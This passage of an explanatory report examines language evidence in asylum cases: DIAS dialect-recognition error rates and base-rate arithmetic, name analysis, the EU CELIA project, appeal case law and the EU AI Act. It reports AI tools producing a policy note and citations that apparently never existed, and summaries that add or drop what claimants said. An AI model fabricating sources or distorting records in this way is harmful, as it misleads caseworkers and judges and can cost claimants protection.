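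Caseworkers record whether a DIAS report supports the claimant's stated origin. Reports did not support it in 22 per cent of cases in 2022 and 19 per cent in the first half of 2023. The government declined to give absolute numbers and warned that the data were of limited reliability because staff had entered them by hand.

The 2021 figures are another reason for caution, because the contradiction rates seem to cover only some of the tests. Stateless people accounted for 0.7 per cent of the 15,052 tests that year, or about 105, but the government gave no contradiction rate for them because it had fewer than ten cases to work from. It is unclear how staff came to record a result in the tests the rates do cover.

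The rates also differ enormously by nationality, as the Bundesregierung's 2022 answer shows.

| Claimed nationality | Reports not supporting the claimant, 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | 8.7% | 72.2% |

Neither Sudan nor Yemen has its own dialect model, which is the most obvious explanation for their high rates in 2022. But it doesn't explain why Yemen's rate rose from 8.7 per cent in 2021 to 72.2 per cent in 2022. A sudden change in how truthful Yemeni claimants were is unlikely. Retraining the models may have changed the label given to Yemeni speech, or staff may have changed which label they expected for Yemenis. The number of Yemenis tested may also have been very small, since 13 out of 18 people would give 72.2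 per cent.

The table is reassuring for Moroccans. If DIAS contradicts false claims at least as often as true ones, it contradicted at most about 3 per cent of truthful Moroccans in early 2022. Maghrebi Arabic differs a lot from the other four kinds, and few people have a reason to pretend to be Moroccan. The software was trained on fewer than a third as many recordings of Maghrebi as of Levantine Arabic, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

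People who said they were Syrian took half of all the tests in early 2022, so they probably account for most of the contradictory reports. Some of them may have lied about this, because Syrian nationality almost guaranteed protection. Others will have been Syrians who came from the east of the country or had spent years abroad. The figures don't separate the two groups.

### How many of the contradicted claimants told the truth

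A test that is right 87 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the claimants whose stated origin it contradicts. This happens when the base rate, the share of claimants whose stated origin is false, is low enough.

Assume that DIAS wrongly contradicts 13 per cent of truthful claimants and rightly contradicts 87 per cent of those who give a false origin. Call the base rate *p*. The contradictory reports then consist of 87 per cent of the false claims and 13 per cent of the true ones, and together they have to make up the 19 per cent seen in early 2023:

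0.87*p* + 0.13(1 − *p*) = 0.19

This gives *p* = 0.06 ÷ 0.74, or about 8 per cent. Out of 1,000 claimants, 81 would have given a false origin and 919 a true one. DIAS would contradict about 71 of the false claims and about 119 of the true ones. So of the 190 people with a contradictory report, 119, or 63 per cent, would have told the truth. They are the majority because truthful claimants greatly outnumber untruthful ones.

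A supportive report would be much more dependable. Only about 10 of the 810 people who received one would have given a false origin.

The same calculation fails with a recognition rate of 80 per cent, because DIAS would then contradict 20 per cent of claimants even if all of them told the truth, and it actually contradicted only 19 per cent. Either the software recognised more than 80 per cent of truthful claimants correctly, or the records are incomplete. For 2022, when the rate for Arabic was about 85 per cent and 22 per cent of reports contradicted the claimant, the calculation gives a base rate of false claims of 10 per cent, with 61 per cent of the contradicted claimants telling the truth.

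The result depends heavily on how often the software's output conflicts with a truthful claim. The next table varies only this rate, keeping the 19 per cent and assuming that DIAS detects 87 per cent of false claims.

| Truthful claimants wrongly contradicted | Implied share of false claims | Contradicted claimants who told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 17% | 22% |
| 10% | 12% | 46% |
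| 13% | 8% | 63% |
| 15% | 6% | 75% |
| 18% | 1% | 93% |

The official figures are compatible with any row of the table, so nobody outside the BAMF can tell whether a contradictory report is usually right or wrong. The BAMF could find out only by following up people whose true origin it later established.

### Why the official rate may not fit the calculation

The recognition rate measures how often DIAS puts the right dialect label on a test recording. The calculation wrongly uses it as a measure of how the software treats true and false claims.

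The share of false claims that DIAS catches may be higher or lower than 87 per cent. If an Egyptian claims to be Syrian, any label other than Levantine will contradict his claim, even a wrong one such as Gulf, so DIAS may catch more than 87 per cent of such claims. If a Jordanian claims to be Syrian, only a mistake by the software will contradict his claim, because Jordanians also speak Levantine Arabic. DIAS would then flag 13 per cent of true Syrians and 13 per cent of Jordanians posing as Syrians, so its result would not help to tell them apart.

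The 87 per cent also applies only to Arabic, while the 19 per cent covers every language tested. About 23 per cent of the tests in 2023 were on Afghans. If the error rate was 27 per cent for them, as the 2022 rate for Dari and Farsi suggests, and 13 per cent for everyone else, DIAS would wrongly contradict about 16 per cent of truthful claimants overall. Roughly four in five of the people it contradicted would then have told the truth.

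The BAMF tests people whose origin it cannot otherwise establish. Beck points out that this group is likely to include many people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries. These speakers are the hardest for the software to classify, so tests on recordings with one clear label per speaker would overstate its accuracy in use.

A contradictory result can also be more reliable if staff test people they have good grounds to doubt. Under the assumptions of the worked example, if 30 per cent of those tested have given a false origin, 26 per cent of the claimants the test contradicts are truthful, instead of 63 per cent. The BAMF now tests far fewer people than in 2023, so the old figures may be a poor guide to how reliable a contradictory report is today.

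Finally, someone has to decide the correct label for each test recording. If linguists do this by listening, the recognition rate measures how often the system agrees with the linguists, who also make mistakes.

### Why laboratory scores drop on new recordings

Published research on Arabic dialects shows that a system's accuracy depends heavily on the recordings used to test it. In *Yet Another Model for Arabic Dialect Identification* (2023), Kulkarni and Aldarmaki reported 96.9 per cent accuracy on a public collection of YouTube clips in 17 national dialects. In the 2025 round of NADI, a competition for software that identifies Arabic dialects, the best system was right 79.8 per cent of the time with only eight dialects to choose from. Fewer options should have made the task easier, so the lower score probably reflects clips that differed from the ones the systems had learned from.

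This is partly because software can learn differences in recording conditions as well as in dialect. An i-vector summarises how a recording sounds, including the speaker's voice, the telephone and the room. If most of the Gulf Arabic recordings in a training set come from one project, and the Iraqi ones come from another that used a different kind of telephone line, the software can separate the two dialects partly by the sound of the line. It will do well if the developers test it on recordings held back from the same two projects. On an office telephone in Heidelberg, the sound of the line will either be no help or point to the wrong dialect.

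Speech recognition has the same weakness, as Rahman's Pashto models showed. Training DIAS on the BAMF's own samples should reduce the problem, because those came through the same telephones. It is impossible to judge from the published rate whether it did, because the government attributes that rate only to "overall tests".

A convincing test would record new speakers whose origins are known from reliable documents, using the BAMF's telephones. It would include people from border areas and people who have lived abroad, and report a separate result for each claimed country.

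### The name analysis software

The BAMF uses a second program for claimants with Arabic names who have no document showing how to spell the name in Latin letters. The program mainly produces a uniform spelling, which reduces the confusion caused when one person's name appears in several versions. It also indicates whether the name is common or rare in the country the claimant comes from, using a collection of about a billion names. The government won't explain in detail how the program works because the developer owns that information.

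The BAMF used automatic dialect recognition 27,385 times in 2022 and 16,654 times in the first half of 2023. In 2022 the result supported the claimant in 26 per cent of cases, did not support the claimant in 25 per cent, and gave no usable indication in 49 per cent. In the first half of 2023 the figures were 24, 27 and 49 per cent.

When the name-analysis program either supported or contradicted a claimant's stated origin, it contradicted it about half the time. DIAS contradicted roughly one claimant in five over the same period. The two programs didn't test exactly the same people, but the gap is too wide for both to be good guides to who is telling the truth. Names are weak evidence of origin because families cross borders, many Arabic names are common from Morocco to Iraq, and even a name that is rare in a country belongs to some people there. A caseworker who finds both results in a file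 should not give them equal weight.

### The objections and the BAMF's reply

Mark Liberman directs the consortium that supplies most of the training recordings. When the BAMF extended DIAS to Dari, Farsi and Pashto, he told AlgorithmWatch that drawing sharp lines between them was "probably pretty much hopeless" (*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*). He argued that there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect, and that Dari and Pashto are less standardised than European national languages.

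Liberman added that he was no expert on these languages, and the objection is much stronger for some of them than for others. Dari and Iranian Persian are varieties of one language and blend into each other around Herat. Many Afghans also grew up in Iran and speak as Iranians do. Pashto is a separate language that a Dari speaker can't understand without learning it. The low recognition rate for Pashto, 78 per cent, is therefore more surprising than the 73 per cent for Dari and Farsi. It suggests that problems other than blurred boundaries, such as the quality of the recordings, reduced the software's accuracy.

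Manzotti, a doctoral researcher in law, would object even to a perfect dialect recogniser, because refugee law is concerned with nationality, which speech can't prove. Critics of expert analysis make the same point. Manzotti also objects that when people are tested at registration, the interviewer reads the machine's result before hearing the claimant's own account and plans the questions around it. She finds it hard to believe that this creates no prejudice.

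One practical reason to record claimants early is that they may later pick up the speech of other residents in a reception centre. The BAMF could still leave the report unopened until the claimant has described where they grew up and lived, and then compare the two. This would cost almost nothing, but the BAMF would lose the advantage it values most, which is having questions ready for the interview.

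Manzotti also objects to the standard of proof. The BAMF instructs the staff who take applications to call for a test when a claimant's origin cannot be established beyond doubt. Manzotti argues that refugee law normally requires claimants to show, at most, that their stated nationality is more likely than not to be correct. The BAMF thus expects near-certainty from claimants while accepting a rather inaccurate program as its own evidence.

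This objection partly confuses the decision to seek more evidence with the decision on the claim. An authority may seek more evidence whenever it has doubts and still decide the claim by the lower standard. The objection is fair if a claimant who would have met the lower standard without the test fails because of it. Nobody knows how often that happens because, according to Beck, the BAMF cannot say exactly how caseworkers weigh the report.

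Beck worries that caseworkers may trust DIAS too much. The speech sample and the claimant's statements are often the only information about origin, and the BAMF does not specifically train its staff on automation bias. Claimants learn little about how the software works, so they have little basis for challenging its results. No court case about DIAS was pending in June 2026. Beck has no data on how often the result changes a decision, which is as much a weakness in the BAMF's record-keeping as in Beck's argument.

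For years, the BAMF has replied that DIAS provides one hint among many, that the result can "neither confirm nor refute" where someone comes from, and that the caseworker decides on all the evidence. An early version of the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, BAMF's internal instructions, already required contradictory results to be raised at the interview. If serious doubts remain after the interview, the office can in exceptional cases order an expert language analysis with a new recording, but it doesn't count how often it does this.

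These are real safeguards, but the BAMF has sometimes claimed more for the tool. In the same early instructions, it said the analysis could support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin.

Calling the result a hint also does not specify how much weight a caseworker should give it. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a contradictory report is 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or 6.7, times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. Multiplying the odds of a false claim before the report by 6.7 gives the odds after it.

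The report multiplies the odds that the claimant gave a false origin by 6.7. For a caseworker who assumes that 8 per cent of claimants do so, the probability rises to 37 per cent. For one who already thinks the claimant is as likely to be lying as not, it rises to 87 per cent. The same report therefore leaves the first caseworker thinking that the claimant is probably truthful and the second thinking that he is probably lying. To interpret it properly, both would need to know the base rate, for which the BAMF has no reliable figure.

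### The European successor

Other countries have been interested in DIAS. In 2022 the BAMF was discussing and testing cooperation on language analysis with eight other European countries, and it demonstrated the software in Norway and Switzerland. In 2023 the EUAA announced a ten-year project for a common European platform, in which an AI tool would do a first check and a pool of human analysts would do a second.

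Manzotti predicts that border authorities will use the first check during the screening that the EU's Pact requires before people enter, though the Pact doesn't mention language tests at that stage. At the border, the authorities must finish this screening within seven days and record a nationality. Claimants whose compatriots rarely receive protection then go into a border procedure with fewer safeguards. They can have a note added that the recorded nationality is wrong, but the note doesn't change which procedure they enter. A software error could therefore decide which procedure a person gets before any caseworker has considered the claim.

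The Dutch immigration service (IND) is developing methods for automatic dialect recognition. According to the IND web page *CELIA*, the EU partly funds the project, whose full name is Common European Language Indication and Analysis. In the first phase, from 2024 to the end of 2027, the work on automatic tools covers only Arabic. One tool is fully automatic, like DIAS. Another also needs a transcript of the recording so that it can examine how the speaker pronounces particular sounds. Its results could be easier to check because an expert could listen to the same sounds.

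CELIA has a fast track and a full track. The fast track uses software, a human listener or both to give an indication of whether the speech supports the claimed origin. On the full track, a human expert with native or near-native command of the language and both linguistic and forensic training writes a report.

The IND advises officials to use an indication only to decide whether to believe the stated origin or investigate further, and never to present it as expert evidence. If an authority needs language evidence to justify a refusal, it should order the full analysis. The IND also recommends having the claimant's residential history and level of education available when assessing the speech. DIAS lacks this information, which is especially relevant for someone who grew up in two countries.

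The rule would take some effort to follow on the German scale. If DIAS contradicted the claims of 19 per cent of the people it tested in 2023, an analysis for each of them would have required about 8,200 expert reports that year. Britain bought 4,760 in about four years. At British prices the German reports would have cost around £2 million, and a government could find the money more easily than the experts. In practice fewer reports would be needed, since many doubts are resolved at the interview. But where experts are short, officials will be tempted to rely on the software's indication instead of an expert analysis, without ever citing it as the reason for a refusal.

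The IND treats any automatic tool as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The first phase is meant to establish whether such a tool can give reliable results, and in which cases. No authority will be able to use the tool in asylum procedures before 2028.

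## Challenging language evidence on appeal

An authority that refuses a claim because of a language error is unlikely to discover the error itself. The claimant has to find the error and prove it, usually to a judge who doesn't speak the language, while the factual findings can still be changed.

### Which judges can change the facts

Most countries have one level of appeal that can decide the facts again, and the courts above it mainly check whether that decision was lawful.

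| Country | Who can decide the facts again | What the courts above ask |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | First-tier Tribunal, at a hearing with new evidence | Whether the tribunal made an error of law |
| United States | Immigration judge, when the asylum office has not granted the claim | The appeals board asks whether the judge's facts were clearly wrong. Federal courts accept the facts unless any reasonable judge would have to disagree |
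| Germany | Administrative court, which must investigate the facts itself | Higher courts hear few cases, mostly on questions of general importance |
| Canada | Refugee Appeal Division, mostly on the written record | Whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair |

A first appeal can take a long time to decide. In one recent British case, the Home Office refused a man's claim in May 2024, and a First-tier judge dismissed his appeal almost 18 months later, in November 2025. The First-tier Tribunal refused him permission to appeal further in February 2026, so he applied directly to the Upper Tribunal. If his file had contained a wrong date, his lawyers would have had almost 18 months to find it before the judge's decision, and very little chance of correcting it afterwards.

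A factual mistake can sometimes lead to a legal error. Solicitors Journal reports that in 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal by a claimant known as AM because the first judge's reasoning about credibility was flawed. The judge had accepted that some of AM's account might be true, but had not identified which parts, or explained why the claim failed if those parts included the events before AM fled. A claimant would have a similar complaint if they gave the first judge a corrected translation and the judge ignored it, but not if they never produced the correction.

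There is also a narrow exception for mistakes of fact. In *E v Secretary of State* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that such a mistake can make a decision unlawful if nobody can seriously dispute the true fact, the claimant and their advisers were not responsible for the mistake, and it played a material part in the reasoning. A missing "not" in an interview record could meet these conditions if the recording is clear. But the Home Office has to send claimants the interview recording, so a higher court may well ask why their lawyers didn't check it.

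### Finding the error and proving it

When a caseworker refuses a claim because two accounts differ, the refusal letter normally identifies the difference but doesn't have to explain how the English text was produced. To challenge the translation, the claimant must first suspect that it is wrong, which is hard for someone who can't read it.

A judge may not be able to find out who or what translated a document. According to Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British judge could not establish whether an interpreter or an online tool had translated a man's witness statement, and the man could not check the English himself. The court's interpreter read the statement to him at the hearing. After he made one change, it became his evidence, but the judge disbelieved his account and dismissed the appeal. Reading the statement back was a simple way to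 deal with the doubt about that document, but it could not correct any errors an earlier interpreter or app had put in the file.

Software that an authority uses internally is harder to find out about. To learn how the Home Office uses its two AI tools, Open Rights Group relied on eleven written questions from two MPs, letters from two ministers and six responses to freedom of information requests. These showed how the tools work in general, but a claimant can't use them to find out what a summary left out of their own case.

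Once claimants know about the tool, they need the material to test it.

| Evidence | What the claimant needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Translated statement | The original text | There may be none if the claimant dictated into an app |
| Machine interpreting | The claimant's voice and the device's output | Several authorities' devices delete both |
| British AI summary | The version that the caseworker read | The Home Office doesn't show it to claimants |
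| Expert language analysis | The recording, the report and the samples used for comparison | Native speakers often work from memory |
| DIAS report | The recording, the percentages, the list of dialects and error rates for each | The German government gives no error rates by dialect |

The exact version of a summary matters because a language model can summarise the same interview differently each time. Illingworth reconstructed the Home Office's undisclosed prompt and ran it a hundred times to show how the results vary. A lawyer who gave the transcript to the same model would therefore probably not get the summary that the caseworker read.

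The claimant also has to show that the error mattered. Suppose the Home Office disbelieves a man for three reasons: his statement dates his arrest to June but his interview record dates it to July, he has no proof of party membership, and he crossed Italy without claiming asylum there. A new translation proves that he said July both times. The judge can accept this and still dismiss the appeal for the other two reasons. The man's lawyer will have a stronger case if they can show that the date affected those reasons too, for instance if the caseworker rejected a letter from the party because it also dated the arrest to July.

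The expert a claimant needs depends on the error. A qualified translator can compare a document with its English version, and an interpreter can listen to a recording, but disputing a report on the claimant's origin requires a linguist who knows the dialects on both sides of the border. To challenge a dialect recognition score, the claimant may also need someone who understands how such software is tested. A bilingual relative can find errors for free, but a judge will probably give more weight to an independent translator.

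British judges notice when no one has confirmed that a translation is accurate. In an appeal that later reached the Upper Tribunal, the First-tier judge remarked that court papers about the prosecution of the claimant's father had no translator's statement of accuracy. This was one of several weaknesses in the evidence, including the lack of any evidence of how the claimant had obtained the papers.

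Using a chatbot to check a translation before paying an expert can put client confidentiality at risk. The Upper Tribunal has warned that uploading client material to open tools such as ChatGPT breaches confidentiality and waives legal privilege, which protects a lawyer's communications with a client from disclosure to the other side. According to EIN, the tribunal said such a breach might have to be reported to the lawyers' regulator and the data protection authority. A tool that keeps client data private would avoid this problem, but its output would still need a human check before it could serve as evidence.

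Claimants in Britain have 14 days to appeal but can normally submit evidence until five days before the hearing. They can therefore use much of the time between refusal and hearing to find an expert, if someone spots the error in the language evidence early enough. Solicitors Journal's *IK v Home Secretary* describes a case in which the claimant's representatives missed the evidence deadline, uploading documents on the morning of a hearing in November 2025. The judge adjourned the hearing, but the representatives filed no more evidence by the next deadline and lodged a further witness statement only days before the new hearing in August 2026. The judge criticised them and dismissed the appeal.

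### Translation and interpreting errors in court

American courts have ruled on interpreting errors for decades. The main cases involve human interpreters, or the lack of an interpreter, but a machine can cause the same kind of unfairness.

In *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000), the immigration appeals board had disbelieved a Guatemalan claimant who spoke Quiché, a Mayan language now usually spelled K'iche'. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that incompetent interpreting had made his hearing unfair and sent the case back. It identified three kinds of evidence of bad interpreting: words shown to be translated wrongly, answers that don't fit the questions, and a witness saying he doesn't understand. A lawyer can find the last two in an English transcript without hiring anyone, but both are likely to disappear when software turns a confused exchange into fluent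 sentences.

The claimant had to prove both that the interpreting was bad and that it had harmed his case. In *Acewicz v. INS* (1993), the same court had rejected some Polish claimants' complaints about the interpreting at their hearings because they could not show that a better translation would have changed the result.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether an interview on arrival can be used to disbelieve a claimant. In *Balasubramanrim v. INS* (1998), the appeals board disbelieved a Sri Lankan Tamil because his testimony differed from his airport interview, which he gave without an interpreter. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, found the airport record too unreliable to support that conclusion and sent the case back. In *Ramsameachire v. Ashcroft* (2004), another Sri Lankan had an interpreter at his airport interview, and the Second Circuit accepted the interview as a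 sound reason to disbelieve his asylum claim. It sent back only his separate claim for protection from torture. The court considered whether the record was word for word or only a summary, whether the officer had asked about persecution, whether the claimant had reason to fear officials, and whether his answers suggested he had understood. Notes taken from a translation app without a recording would do badly on at least the first and last of these factors.

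British judges give more weight to complaints that come early. In *TS (Eritrea)* (2019), the Upper Tribunal advised that appeal judges will usually be slow to overturn a decision because of interpreting problems at the hearing, and that claimants should raise such problems at the time. This advice is sensible when a claimant can't understand the interpreter, but much harder to follow when the interpreter speaks the claimant's language well and makes the mistake in English, because the claimant doesn't notice it.

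The British case with the clearest evidence of AI translation is *AA v Secretary of State*, which First-tier Judge CJ Williams decided on 5 October 2026. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying he knew the claimant from political activity in Egypt and that the claimant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. The barrister Lee recounts in *AA v SOSHD* (2026) that YR first told the judge that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit or use more neutral wording, closing with "let me know and I can adjust it". When asked about AI, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

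The judge found it unfortunate that the claimant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing this, and that the witness had not signed a statement of truth. The Home Office's representative objected that YR had claimed more about the claimant's political role than the claimant had, but he did not argue that the translation made the letter less reliable. The case therefore set no rule on how much weight a judge should give to a machine translation that a relative has checked.

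It is reasonable to doubt that the daughter compared every word, because a line-by-line check should have found the sentence at the end that had no counterpart in the Arabic. She may have checked only the parts her father had written, or checked carefully and thought the last line harmless. The Home Office could have asked for the Arabic original and had an interpreter read the disputed passage, which would have taken minutes. The judge learned of ChatGPT only because the chatbot had added an offer of further help. A dedicated translation app would have left no such trace, and the letter would have looked like the daughter's work.

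### Rulings on origin reports

British courts have ruled more fully on expert language analysis than on machine translation. The Upper Tribunal's main early decision was *RB (Somalia)* in 2010. The claimant said they belonged to the Bajuni, a minority on Somalia's southern coast who speak a variety of Swahili. The language analysis company Sprakab concluded that the claimant's speech pointed to Kenya. The tribunal dismissed the appeal and advised other judges to give Sprakab's reports considerable weight. It expected anyone who disagreed with a report to answer its particular points, though it did not call the reports infallible. It also accepted that Sprakab's analysts could remain anonymous. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2012.

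This made a counter-report almost a necessity. A claimant who simply insisted "I am Somali" had not answered a point about vowels.

Two Scottish cases then reached the Supreme Court as *MN and KY* (2014). Both claimants said they came from the Benadiri, another Somali minority, and Sprakab had again linked their speech to Kenya. The Scottish appeal court had ruled for the claimants, and the Supreme Court dismissed the Home Office's appeals. It decided that the tribunal in *RB* had gone too far in telling other judges how much weight to give one company's reports. The analysts' anonymity did not automatically rule out their evidence, but judges had to be satisfied that the analysts were qualified to give each opinion. Sprakab's analysts had also commented on how well the claimants knew the places they said they came from, without showing that they were qualified to do so.

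The rulings did not establish that either claimant was Somali, and they left Sprakab in business. Matras calls the decisions of 2012 to 2014 ambivalent, because the courts accepted that the company was qualified in principle but criticised its secrecy about its consultants' qualifications and its "advocacy role" for the Home Office. For claimants, the most useful part of the rulings is the distinction between kinds of opinion, because an analyst may give good evidence on a person's vowels but poor evidence on whether that person should know the name of a local market.

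The Home Office contracted Verified in 2015, and English tribunals have criticised the company's two-hypothesis reports since 2017. According to Matras, the tribunals have also continued to find faults in Sprakab's reports. His team at Manchester wrote counter-reports for several dozen appeals between 2014 and 2020, and as far as he knows, the claimants won all of them.

That is strong evidence that a good counter-report can persuade a judge, but much weaker evidence of how often the companies were wrong. Lawyers choose which reports to challenge, and a lawyer whose own expert agreed with the Home Office would have little reason to show the judge the expert's report. Judges may also have allowed some of the appeals for reasons unrelated to language. Several dozen is also a small number compared with the thousands of reports the Home Office bought in those years, though many of those will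 have supported the claimant.

In some legal systems, Matras notes, linguists who challenge a government's language report must qualify as expert witnesses at the level courts require, while the people who write those reports don't. After *MN and KY*, a British judge can still ask what qualified an anonymous analyst to give an opinion, but it helps if the claimant's lawyer raises the question.

Dutch courts generally treat a report by the immigration service's own language unit as expert advice, which the service may rely on unless the claimant gives concrete reasons for doubting it. Giving such reasons usually means paying for a counter-report on the same recording. Few claimants seem to have obtained one. Only eight of the 124 old analyses checked after the Dutch amnesty had a counter-report, though some of the 124 will have favoured the claimant. Five of the eight counter-reports supported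 a false origin, so a disagreement between experts doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

### The policy document that nobody could find

The British refusal that rested on a possibly invented document concerned a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child. She said she had survived a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence, and that her husband would kill her if she returned. The Law Platform, a legal news site summarising a Guardian report of July 2026, gives the fullest account of the ruling.

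In its refusal letter, the Home Office cited a July 2021 country policy note on Morocco as evidence that women in her position could get enough protection there. The Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it had ever existed. The judge thought the references had the hallmarks of AI-generated text. If AI was the cause, he wrote, this was "an extremely serious failing", which he compared to relying on bogus evidence. The appeal was still pending when the report appeared.

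The Home Office has not confirmed that anyone used AI. It later produced an unpublished internal note on Morocco, which it had not disclosed during the case. A caseworker could have confused that note with a published one, but this would not explain the refusal letter's conclusion. The internal note did not describe Morocco as generally safe for women facing forced marriage or domestic violence, and it recorded that child marriage was widespread. The case is good evidence that a false reference can get through the Home Office's checks, but only moderate evidence that a language model invented it.

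In a similar Canadian case, the Federal Court found that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation in taking away the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016 (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). The judge held that the error undermined the decision.

Lawyers who cite false cases can face personal consequences. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal referred one supervising solicitor to the regulator over false citations, but not another practitioner who had already reported the mistake. When an official cites a false case, the decision is usually set aside, but this helps the claimant only if someone has checked the citation.

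### Why few rulings don't mean few errors

No authority appears to publish appeal results by language tool. The Upper Tribunal's *Immigration and asylum chamber* register listed 45,871 decisions, including some from 2026. It has columns for reference number, status, date and country, but none for type of evidence or software. A researcher would have to search the text of the decisions, and would find only cases in which a judge mentioned the tool.

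Most errors would drop out before that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 refusals depend on a language error:

- 700 of the claimants appeal.
- 140 of them discover the error.
- 70 can prove it by the time of the hearing.
- 50 of those win before the First-tier Tribunal, and the Home Office accepts the result.
- 5 of the other 20 get as far as the Upper Tribunal.

The register would then contain five of the 1,000 errors and none of the 50 that the appeal system had corrected. Some First-tier decisions, including *AA*, are now public too, but adding them would still leave out the 860 people who never appealed or never learned of the error.

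DIAS has been in use for years without a court ruling on it, and no case about it was pending in June 2026. Verfassungsblog points out that claimants can't find out how much the result influenced the decision, which leaves their lawyers little to challenge. German courts also decide the facts themselves. If a court believes a man is Syrian after hearing him, it can grant protection without deciding whether DIAS was wrong. If it doesn't believe him, it can rely on his answers about Aleppo and leave DIAS out of its reasons. The lack of pending cases therefore doesn't show whether DIAS does little harm or makes mistakes that nobody can prove.

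Better records would help to tell these apart. An authority could note in each file which tools and versions it used and for which language, and a tribunal could record whether a language error was one of its reasons for allowing an appeal. British judges allowed about 5,600 asylum appeals in 2025, so if language errors had decided 2 per cent of them, more than 100 cases would have been affected.

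Even then, a simple comparison of success rates could mislead. People whose claimed origin conflicts with the DIAS result may lose more appeals because the software is right, because judges trust it too much, or because these claimants have fewer documents. The effect of the British summary tool is also hard to measure because all caseworkers received it in April 2026, so no similar decisions were made without it at the same time. If the Home Office had first introduced it in randomly chosen units, it could have compared their appeals with those of the other units. If many appeals take as long as the one that ended in November 2025, most appeal results for decisions made with the tool will not arrive before late 2027.

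The most informative study would sample refused claims at random, including those that nobody appealed. An authority could pick 300 and ask bilingual reviewers to compare the original recordings and documents with the English that the caseworker used. If 15 of the 300 refusals depended on a material error, the true rate would probably lie between about 3 and 8 per cent. The results would have to list claims without a surviving recording separately, since leaving them out would hide the cases in which an error is hardest to find.

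## What the law requires of these tools

Claimants could challenge language evidence more easily if authorities had to test their tools, tell claimants about them and hand over their output. An EU law requires much of this for some tools, but those duties don't start until December 2027. For now, claimants in the EU depend on asylum procedure and data protection law, those in Britain on general public law, and those in the United States mainly on interpreter rules that predate the software.

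### The EU's AI Act and its delay

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern systems it classes as high-risk. Point 7(c) of its Annex III covers AI that helps public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must control the quality of the training data and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The authority must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell claimants that the system is helping to decide their cases.

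These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. According to the National Law Review, the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists migration among the fields that now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

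Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, high-risk systems already in use and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, although a significant design change can bring them under the Act sooner. DIAS is already in use, so the BAMF could have until then. It is unclear whether retraining the dialect models, or adding a Kurdish one, would count as a significant change. The automatic tool that the Dutch are developing in the CELIA project won't enter use before 2028, so it would have to comply from the start.

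The Act's general transparency duties mostly started on time, on 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty may cover an app that speaks to a claimant, though an authority could argue that a synthetic voice from a phone is obviously AI. It doesn't cover software that summarises a transcript in an office, because the claimant never deals with it.

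### Which tools can escape the high-risk label

A system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act can still avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. These exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

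The developer decides whether an exception applies. It must record its reasons before the system goes into use, and national authorities can ask to see them. It must also register the system in an EU database, but the Act puts asylum and migration entries in a section closed to the public. A claimant's lawyer therefore can't use the database to find out which of an asylum office's tools are exempt.

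The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that infers a person's origin from recorded speech as high-risk if officials use the result in deciding a claim. The same applies to software that looks for differences bearing on credibility between a claimant's statements. Software that only marks word-for-word differences, without judging whether they matter, can be exempt. So can software that transcribes interviews, translates the transcripts or writes neutral summaries for the file, because the Commission regards these as preparatory tasks. Software loses the exemption if it adds something the claimant didn't say, assesses credibility or connects the statements to the law.

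The draft isn't binding. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, says that regulators will start from it anyway, and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The treatment of summaries is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A filing tool loses its exemption if it hides documents or labels some of them "less useful", because that influences the assessment. But a summary of a 50-page transcript leaves out most of what the claimant said, so it also sorts the useful from the less useful. The invented summary that omitted the guard's question about church would still seem to qualify as neutral, because it adds nothing, contains no comment on credibility and cites no law.

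Invented facts raise a different problem because the Act classifies a system by what its developer intends it to do, and a developer can say that it never intended its model to make things up. A regulator might reply that a developer who knows how often its model adds facts can't call the summaries neutral. The draft supports either reading, and a final version could settle the matter by setting a maximum rate of additions and omissions.

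Collado Lopez, writing for the European Student Think Tank, calls the exceptions a "backdoor" because developers classify their own systems. She also argues that the ban on exempting systems that profile people will keep tools for refugee decisions in the high-risk class. This second argument is convincing for dialect recognition, which uses a person's voice to predict where they come from, but less so for transcription, which predicts nothing about the speaker.

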